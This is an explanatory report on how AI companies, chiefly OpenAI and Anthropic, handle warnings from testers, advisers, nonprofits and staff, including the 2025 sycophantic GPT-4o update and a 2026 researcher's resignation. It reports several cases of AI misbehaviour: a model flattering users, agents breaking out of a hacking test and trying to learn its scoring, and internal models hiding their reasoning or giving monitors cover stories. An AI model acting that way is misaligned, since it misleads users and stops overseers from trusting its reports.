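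Field recruited most of the safety researchers he surveyed through the fellowship that funded the study, and only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. He also had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story that did not mention extinction. Neither kind of text changed their opinions much. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the basic arguments.

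### When the two sides argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, gave people much longer to consider their answers. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people spent several months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events months or a few years ahead. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Leaving out a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

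In spring 2023 the institute tried again, with 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about eight weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for the points their disagreement depended on. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from about 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

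If the sceptics had merely been unaware of the arguments, eight weeks should have changed their estimates more. The institute concluded that the participants had understood each other fairly well but were divided by deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned participants thought that a new and more capable kind of intelligence made past experience a poor guide.

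Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a population collapse or extinction, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected learning the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

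The exercise had only 22 participants, so it cannot show how sceptics and worriers in general would behave. The participants also exchanged public arguments, not secret test results from AI companies, so an insider may still know a fact that would change minds on both sides.

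## OpenAI's testers, appointed advisers and hostile critics, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI faced objections from three groups, some closer to the company than others. Its own testers had doubts about a new version of a model before its release. A council of psychologists and other experts picked by OpenAI opposed a product that the company told them about in advance. Several nonprofits, with no early access or invitation, campaigned against its plan to change its legal structure. Comparing these cases gives some idea of how much a critic's distance from the company matters, since the company is the same in each. But OpenAI would have had to give up much more to accept some of the objections than others.

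### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, one of its language models. It was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to launch comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review it published on 2 May.

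OpenAI turns a raw language model into a chatbot by first training it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

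Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer wins. If thumbs make up 30% of the score, the totals are

honest answer: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering answer: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training now pushes the model towards flattery, even though most of the score still comes from a signal that rates honesty higher.

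Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which are prepared sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests and an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new model so that the company can compare their reactions with reactions to the old one. Experts on its staff also spent time talking to the model, a step they informally call "vibe checks".

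The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of the tests before launch measured either. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

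It isn't clear that OpenAI should have acted on its testers' doubts. A feeling that a model is slightly off is a very vague warning, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers had felt the same about harmless updates. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much weight the doubts deserved.

But OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence against the testers' concerns than they seemed. The tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a sycophantic model would score well because of its sycophancy. Users' approval was therefore not an independent check on the training. The testers' judgement was closer to one, since their job was to compare the model's behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI would also have lost little by delaying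 the personality change for a few weeks to find out what the testers meant.

OpenAI discounted the testers' view but did not dismiss it, and nobody could have called the testers uninformed, because they had used the model. Part of their difficulty was that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a tester who found the model too agreeable had no test on which to fail it.

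After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is somebody's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates together with their known limitations. The promise about judgement matters most for the testers, but OpenAI still decides when a tester's unease is serious enough to block a launch. The company did not publish what the testers wrote, so outsiders can't tell how clear a warning it had overruled.

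### The well-being council and adult mode

In its review, OpenAI concluded that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (October 2025) introduced a council of outside specialists. The members included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help to treat depression and anxiety. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally, and their advice had shaped, for example, the wording of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The council was to advise and ask questions, but OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

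Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He had not told his staff in advance. He argued that the company should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world".

The council's opinion of this became public in March 2026 through a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times also ran as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI told them in January that it was going ahead anyway. People familiar with the meeting said the members were unanimous and furious. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of members at eight.

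Their main reasons were that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to access them. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

Errors in OpenAI's age-estimation system supported the worry about minors. At one point the system, which was still being built, was classifying about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate 12 million of them would count as adults. Many would never look for erotica, and the rate may have fallen since, but even a tenth of that number would be 1.2 million children.

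An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system would be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but neither addresses the council's objection, because how many errors are tolerable depends on what a child can access when the system makes one. OpenAI could let in fewer minors by treating every doubtful user as a minor, but it would then shut out more adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* noted that adults were already complaining that ChatGPT took them for teenagers.

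A perfect age check would do nothing about dependence among adults. To address that, the spokeswoman said, OpenAI trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need relationships in the real world. The company also planned to allow only text, with no erotic images, voice or video, and to monitor the long-term effects. These measures were relevant, but the April 2025 update had shown that a model's behaviour could drift from what OpenAI intended without its tests detecting it, and monitoring detects harm only after it has begun.

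OpenAI's own employees had reached similar conclusions. In internal documents they listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a pull towards more extreme material and the crowding out of offline relationships. Their caution dated from 2021, when executives noticed that a text adventure game built on an OpenAI model sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation they had not asked for. Late that year, safety staff wrote the company's first ban on erotic content.

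Other employees had misgivings about the ban, because people had once used similar reasoning to forbid LGBT content. The council had no special authority on how far a company should restrict what adults read. It had some on how people become dependent on technology, though probably nobody yet had good long-term evidence about erotic chatbots. Altman had suggested that explicit content would bring growth and extra revenue, so OpenAI was not a disinterested judge of the risk.

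In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, which it had planned to launch in the first quarter. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered more to more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Later that month OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, investors and employees had raised concerns, and the company had struggled to train models to write erotica after training them to avoid it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the company now wanted to wait for long-term research.

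The council got the result it wanted, but its influence on the decision is doubtful. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits advisers, but OpenAI had heard the council's unanimous objection in January and kept to its plan for weeks afterwards. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes other pressures. OpenAI was dropping what it called "side quests" to concentrate on business customers, and had scrapped its video app Sora less than a week earlier. Investors had also seen Elon Musk's xAI face threats of legal action, and bans in some regions, after people used its chatbot Grok to make undressed images of others, including minors.

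Thubron also reports that Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI, spoke out against adult mode and that the company later fired her. OpenAI says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition.

In early September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and OpenAI had set no launch date for an adult-content option, according to the Brazilian report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI began rolling out a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol them automatically. That plan also requires OpenAI to guess ages correctly.

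### Subpoenas to the nonprofits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was trying to reorganise to give its for-profit business more independence. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, had sued to stop this. OpenAI countersued, claiming that he was trying to damage the company, and in August a judge ruled that he would have to face those claims (Malay Mail, 2025). Musk had also offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help pay for it, according to *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). So OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether competitors were behind some of the opposition to its plans.

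OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven received them, according to Hayden Field's 2025 report for The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity; the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter; and two very small groups, Encode and The Midas Project.

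Encode, which had three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California law that makes developers of the most capable AI models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It had also filed an amicus brief, an argument submitted to the court by a non-party, in Musk's case. In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin kept quiet until the governor had signed the law, then accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

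OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on X that Encode had been quick to support Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that for a safety organisation to take Musk's side "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon said subpoenas were a routine way to find out, and that a group with nothing relevant to hand over could simply say so. He published OpenAI's requests so that people could judge their purpose.

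The list had nine items, and thezvi reproduces it in *OpenAI #15* with much hostile commentary. Several items fit Kwon's explanation, such as a request for documents about any donation from Musk. But OpenAI also asked Encode to identify every funder and to hand over all its documents and communications about SB 53 and about changes to OpenAI's structure. Legislators were still debating SB 53 when the subpoena arrived. Kwon answered that "all" is standard wording, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only commented on how to fit it to other standards. Calvin disputed this, because OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements.

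Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would hand over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI did not respond. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk was paying him, he would have answered "man I wish". His group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Future of Life Institute had the most visible link to Musk, who had signed its 2023 letter. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre called OpenAI's demands "quite broad" and did not discuss funding in the statement Field quotes.

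Kwon's suspicion depended on the idea that a safety group would be unlikely to oppose the restructuring unless somebody hostile to OpenAI was behind it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, objected that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If he is right, a group's opposition was very weak evidence of who was funding it, because a group without Musk's money would probably have opposed the plan too.

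Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, raised further problems with Kwon's account. Encode's brief already included information about funding. At least three other recipients had filed no brief in Musk's case, and all the groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk. Their common feature was campaigning against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on one of those campaigns, so he was not neutral either, but most of his claims are easy to check.

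James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such demands might be appropriate between two giant companies but were oppressive against a small nonprofit. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Some of The Midas Project's material came from confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and OpenAI might have learned their names if Johnston had complied in full.

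OpenAI may not have intended all of this. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. But Kwon defended the requests twice rather than blaming the lawyers.

The clearest objection from inside OpenAI came from Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly in a personal capacity. He acknowledged that he might be risking his career, then wrote, "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him on public facts and argue about SB 53 in more productive ways. OpenAI should not do things "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", he wrote. He recalled an earlier crisis over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the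 company. OpenAI had corrected that mistake quickly after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, exposed the agreements, but it did not back down this time.

In late August 2025, in another part of the case, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for documents about Musk's takeover bid and any role Meta had played in it, ruling that these would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes the court as reconsidering its earlier permission after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. The judge found these demands excessive but did not decide whether OpenAI could make the nonprofits comply with its subpoenas. Some critics nonetheless cite the ruling as a rebuke for those subpoenas.

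Kwon and OpenAI's lawyers questioned the nonprofits' motives but did not claim that the groups were ignorant. In the experiments on outside criticism, suspicion of a critic's motives explained people's hostility better than doubts about the critic's experience did. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said that the groups kept dodging the question of who was "really funding them", and that their backers might hold stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. A member of one of the groups said that OpenAI seemed to find it hard to believe that its critics might "actually care about this".

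The San Francisco Foundation was asking how much of the new company the nonprofit would own and who would govern it independently. Those questions needed the same answers whoever was paying for the campaign, though the public would have had good reason to want to know if a competitor had secretly funded it. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said its staff had put such questions to OpenAI at their meeting and that the company's representatives had not answered. She complained that the press was now covering the subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

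OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, shares all but one of its board members with the company. That falls far short of the independent governance the San Francisco Foundation had asked for.

### Knowledge, distance and leverage

The testers knew how the new model behaved over a long conversation, which OpenAI's measurements had missed. They worked at OpenAI, so it had this knowledge too, but no rule required the company to act on what they knew. The council's members knew research on child development, mental health and habits of technology use that few engineers know, and their careers did not depend on whether adult mode succeeded. The nonprofits had heard things in confidence from former employees, and they could take their case to legislators and state officials without anyone's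 permission. OpenAI tried to get some of the nonprofits' information through the courts, but it could have learned what worried them by reading what they had published.

OpenAI does seem to have been more polite to critics who were closer to the company. It weighed the testers' doubts against other evidence and later said the testers had been right. It listened to the council, rejected its advice, and gave some reasons for the decision. It treated the nonprofits as possible agents of a rival.

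The critics differed in more than their distance from OpenAI. The testers wanted at most to delay a small update, while the nonprofits wanted to stop a reorganisation on which the company's future funding might depend. Only the nonprofits were campaigning during a lawsuit, which makes any company more suspicious. The update also went wrong within three days, in front of millions of people. No event could show as quickly whether the council was right about dependence or the nonprofits about governance, so OpenAI was never under the same pressure to admit a mistake to them.

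Being close to OpenAI did not give people much influence when it made decisions, either. The company launched the update despite the testers' doubts, continued with adult mode despite the council's, and went ahead with the restructuring despite the nonprofits'. Beiermeister was far closer to the company than anyone on the council, but her opposition to adult mode also failed to stop it.

Leverage may explain the outcomes better. OpenAI withdrew the update after users' experience turned bad, and it shelved adult mode after investors joined the objectors. Investors are outsiders too, and most probably know less about emotional dependence than a psychologist on the council, but OpenAI needs their money. The nonprofits had nothing similar to withhold. Their best hope was to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing the restructuring while the nonprofits' lawyers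 were busy with OpenAI's subpoenas.

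## How AI company staff received Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026

Unlike many of the critics in the earlier cases, who had never worked for the company they criticised, Jacob Coxon had worked for two of the leading AI companies. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, some insiders publicly agreed with him and others laughed. Several outsiders dismissed the warning as a sales pitch.

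Coxon left two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents that joined the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

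OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-outs by their models about a week apart, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Some outsiders were unimpressed, including a TechCentral.ie columnist who, in *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, attributed the Hugging Face break-in to poor security and to software that imitates hackers without thinking. That may be right about the mechanism, but software that gets in by imitating hackers can do the same damage as a real hacker.

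### What Coxon claimed

According to Gizmodo, Coxon gave the story to the Wall Street Journal before announcing his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. Huamani reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's time in the industry supports some of his claims much better than others. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and because he worked beside them, he can report their views with some authority. He had less time to learn what people thought at Anthropic, where Gizmodo says he spent only months.

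*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were racing to be first because they expected any other winner to act less responsibly.

Coxon's experience helps least with the forecast, because nobody has worked with a system much cleverer than people. Zeteo reported that he told CNN today's models did not scare him as much as the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. He admitted that the precise scenario "sounds a little bit like science fiction", but he found it "frighteningly real", according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* reported that on another programme he compared building superintelligence to summoning an alien species, which he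 called terrifying "even without any concrete scenario".

A listener could reasonably accept Coxon's account of his colleagues and still want more argument for his forecast. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained instead that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. Coxon did urge researchers at the labs to call for different conditions, and in television interviews he asked for regulation at home and abroad, but these requests were a general direction more than a plan.

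### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied on X within two hours. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His team is responsible for producing that plan, so he had reason to make its progress sound better. He disagreed with Coxon's view that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, because he believed it was trying its best.

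Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that nobody could yet reliably align AI and that developers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Nolan, he also wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

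In private, some staff treated the warning as old news that had finally become public. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Another wrote that they had all been saying the same thing. These messages are useful evidence because the employees wrote them to each other and not to persuade the public, although somebody chose which ones to show a reporter.

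The New York Times had spoken to a dozen employees across several companies, and six said some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that Coxon was repeating what others had said before him. The main change was that other employees joined in under their own names.

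Anthropic responded that it built "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. But Hubinger was worried about systems that do not exist yet, and Anthropic's safeguards could be stronger than its competitors' and still fail on those systems. TechCentral.ie also reported that Anthropic had refused to give its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which left outsiders with less evidence for the company's claim.

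### Colleagues who laughed

Others with similar experience were not persuaded. Mesazhi reported that the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and that some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They argued that claims about extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios with no concrete evidence. Coxon had suggested, for example, that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, but had not explained how.

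Some of the sceptics gave reasons rather than only laughing at the warning. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls extinction inevitable. It is weaker against Hubinger's estimate, which allowed for an almost 90% chance that extinction would not happen within ten years and so did not depend on models always turning dangerous.

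Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding an AI safety research company, told the BBC that people joked partly because they had heard for years that AI might kill everyone. If he is right, the jokes are poor evidence of what people believed, since someone can be tired of a warning and still believe it. Jain wanted people to pay attention to concrete risks, such as users or hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions.

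The jokes only partly contradict Coxon. He had complained that OpenAI's staff did not take the danger seriously enough, and a former OpenAI employee who found the fear exaggerated is an example of that. But the jokes do count against his broader statement that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, because some of them plainly don't believe this, though others do.

None of the sceptics Mesazhi quotes called Coxon uninformed. They complained that he had not given enough detail, and one of them had known him at work. This fits the experiments in which people reacted less defensively to criticism from a member of their own group. But Coxon had done the same job as the sceptics, so it would have been odd to call him uninformed, and that alone may explain why they didn't.

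### Staff who think their executives are out of touch

Palisade Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, filmed current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a project called frominside.ai. The researchers said their fears were sincere and not a marketing strategy, according to Seetharaman's Reuters report, *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises qui se précipitent* (in French translation). They also said that AI labs valued employees who developed new models more than those who urged caution.

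Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling that figure "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the leading labs were racing as if blindfolded. He thought nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of everyone's job or perhaps everyone's death.

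These people gave their names and showed their faces, which makes their sincerity easier to believe than if they had been quoted anonymously. Outsiders could also compare promotions and pay to partly check their complaint about who gets rewarded. But people worried about AI started the project to reach the public, so a researcher who thought the fears were overblown would have had little reason to take part.

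In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

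Their reasons were more specific than Coxon's. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that OpenAI used on GPT-4o. A more capable model is also better at earning the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Developers have therefore relied on reading the model's written reasoning to catch it cheating. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, apparent good behavior on a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. An outside critic would have trouble making this argument in detail without access to the models.

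Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. That comes close to calling their own bosses uninformed, the same criticism companies have made of outside critics. Executives can see any test result they ask for, but if they read only a summary, they may miss what a researcher notices after weeks with a model.

Marks had written in September that concern rose with seniority, which seems to contradict these employees. He may have meant senior researchers while they meant executives. A chief executive could also worry sincerely about extinction in general and still underestimate what a particular model did last week. Or the two accounts may describe different companies, since Marks knew Anthropic best and Mills did not say which company each complaint came from.

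OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed the risk in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also pointed to a step Anthropic had already taken, delaying a recent model's pretraining to improve security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson said what evidence would make their company decide not to release a model or not to train the next one.

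### The charge that warnings are marketing

Insiders used to tell critics they did not know enough, but Coxon met nearly the opposite objection, that people from the industry cannot be trusted because they have something to sell. Ioan Marc Jones makes this case for the campaign group Pull The Plug in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026). He calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is, and writes that he can no longer tell whether a new catastrophe is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public, when Coxon resigned. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise describes extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed.

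Jones's essay is only partly dismissive. Like the sceptical staff, he asks how the extinction would happen and what evidence there is for it. He also accepts that AI could pose serious risks by helping to build biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. His claim that the industry's earlier warnings have not come true is less convincing. He counts loss of control among those warnings, but he was writing in October, three months after OpenAI lost control of its agents.

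Scott Alexander, a blogger, collected the motives that cynics attribute to AI companies for warning about AI. The companies might be trying to make their product sound impressive, draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism, or bring about rules so strict that only a few big firms could meet them. Alexander thinks all these explanations are clearly false. He points to worried researchers outside the companies and argues that some company leaders held these fears before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei took part in a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety.

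That record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares in 2026. It is weaker evidence about other executives, whose histories differ, and it doesn't rule out a company making commercial use of a fear its leaders sincerely hold. Alexander himself quotes a New Yorker account in which a policy adviser proposed in 2017 that OpenAI build a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. People who sincerely fear AI and people who mainly want commercial success can work for the same company, and its press office can use the words of either group.

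Alexander also argues that such a plot would be very stupid, and the reaction in Washington gives him some support. After the warnings spread, senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, both called for investigations, according to The Irish Times. A company that only wanted to impress customers could have found an easier way that didn't risk an investigation.

The speakers' financial sacrifices are also evidence of their sincerity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He added, "We are actually just fucking scared", and said this was not a clever marketing trick. Zeteo asked whether he would still do it once the IPO had made those shares worth a fortune. That is a fair question about Thomas's promise, but less fair to ask of Coxon, who had already left and, by Alexander's estimate, had probably given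 up millions of dollars in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

Giving up money shows that a person believes the warning, so these sacrifices rebut the charge that it is marketing. They don't resolve Fraser's doubt about the evidence, because people can sincerely believe things that are false.

Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to warn prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. This is weak evidence for either side. A company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and its lawyers have good reason to list even those it thinks remote, because investors who lose money may sue over any omission.

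Listeners who dismiss outsiders as uninformed and insiders as self-interested have nobody left to listen to. As a former employee, Coxon seemed open to neither objection, but a writer at The Daily Wire still called him "this random guy" and mocked the idea that he was an expert. One of the researchers who had interviewed people at frontier labs and universities about self-improving AI responded more sensibly. Writing on The Attack Surface, he granted that companies have every incentive to exaggerate. But after talking to people, some of whom had no company to promote, he concluded that the idea is "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

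### Why companies carry on despite worried staff

The many employees who fear what they are building continue partly because they do not trust anyone else to build it. Marks wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Suppose the staff of company A put the chance of a disaster at 10% if their company builds superintelligence first, and at 15% if its rival, B, does. If A drops out, B wins and the risk is 15%. If A stays in and has a 50% chance of winning, the average risk is 12.5%, so staying looks like the responsible choice. B's staff, who trust themselves more than they trust A, can make the same calculation in their own favor, so both companies carry on, although at most one can be right that it is the safer one.

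The calculation also leaves out the effect of A's presence on B. Competition may make both companies hurry. If it adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, whichever company wins, A would do better to drop out. An insider who says "somebody worse would do it" therefore needs to estimate how much danger the race adds. People outside the company may estimate this better, because they are less likely to assume that the company is the careful one.

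Executives may find it hard to slow down together even if they want to. The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. But the companies feared that agreeing to pause might break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, and that Chinese companies would catch up. Some researchers also believe that only more powerful AI can work out how to make future AI safe, which would require companies to increase the danger in order to reduce it.

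Financial incentives have the same effect. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of close to $2 trillion when it sold shares, and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Anthropic had gone public by late November. Employees who own shares gain when the company does well, and new shareholders expect growth. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so in purely financial terms human extinction would cost them no more than a bankruptcy. Shareholders and employees would also die, which most of them presumably want to avoid. But a manager can easily put off a delay that will certainly cost money this quarter when the disaster may never happen.

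The most worried employees may also leave, and NDTV lists several who did. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, and William Saunders, another safety researcher, left the same year. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026.

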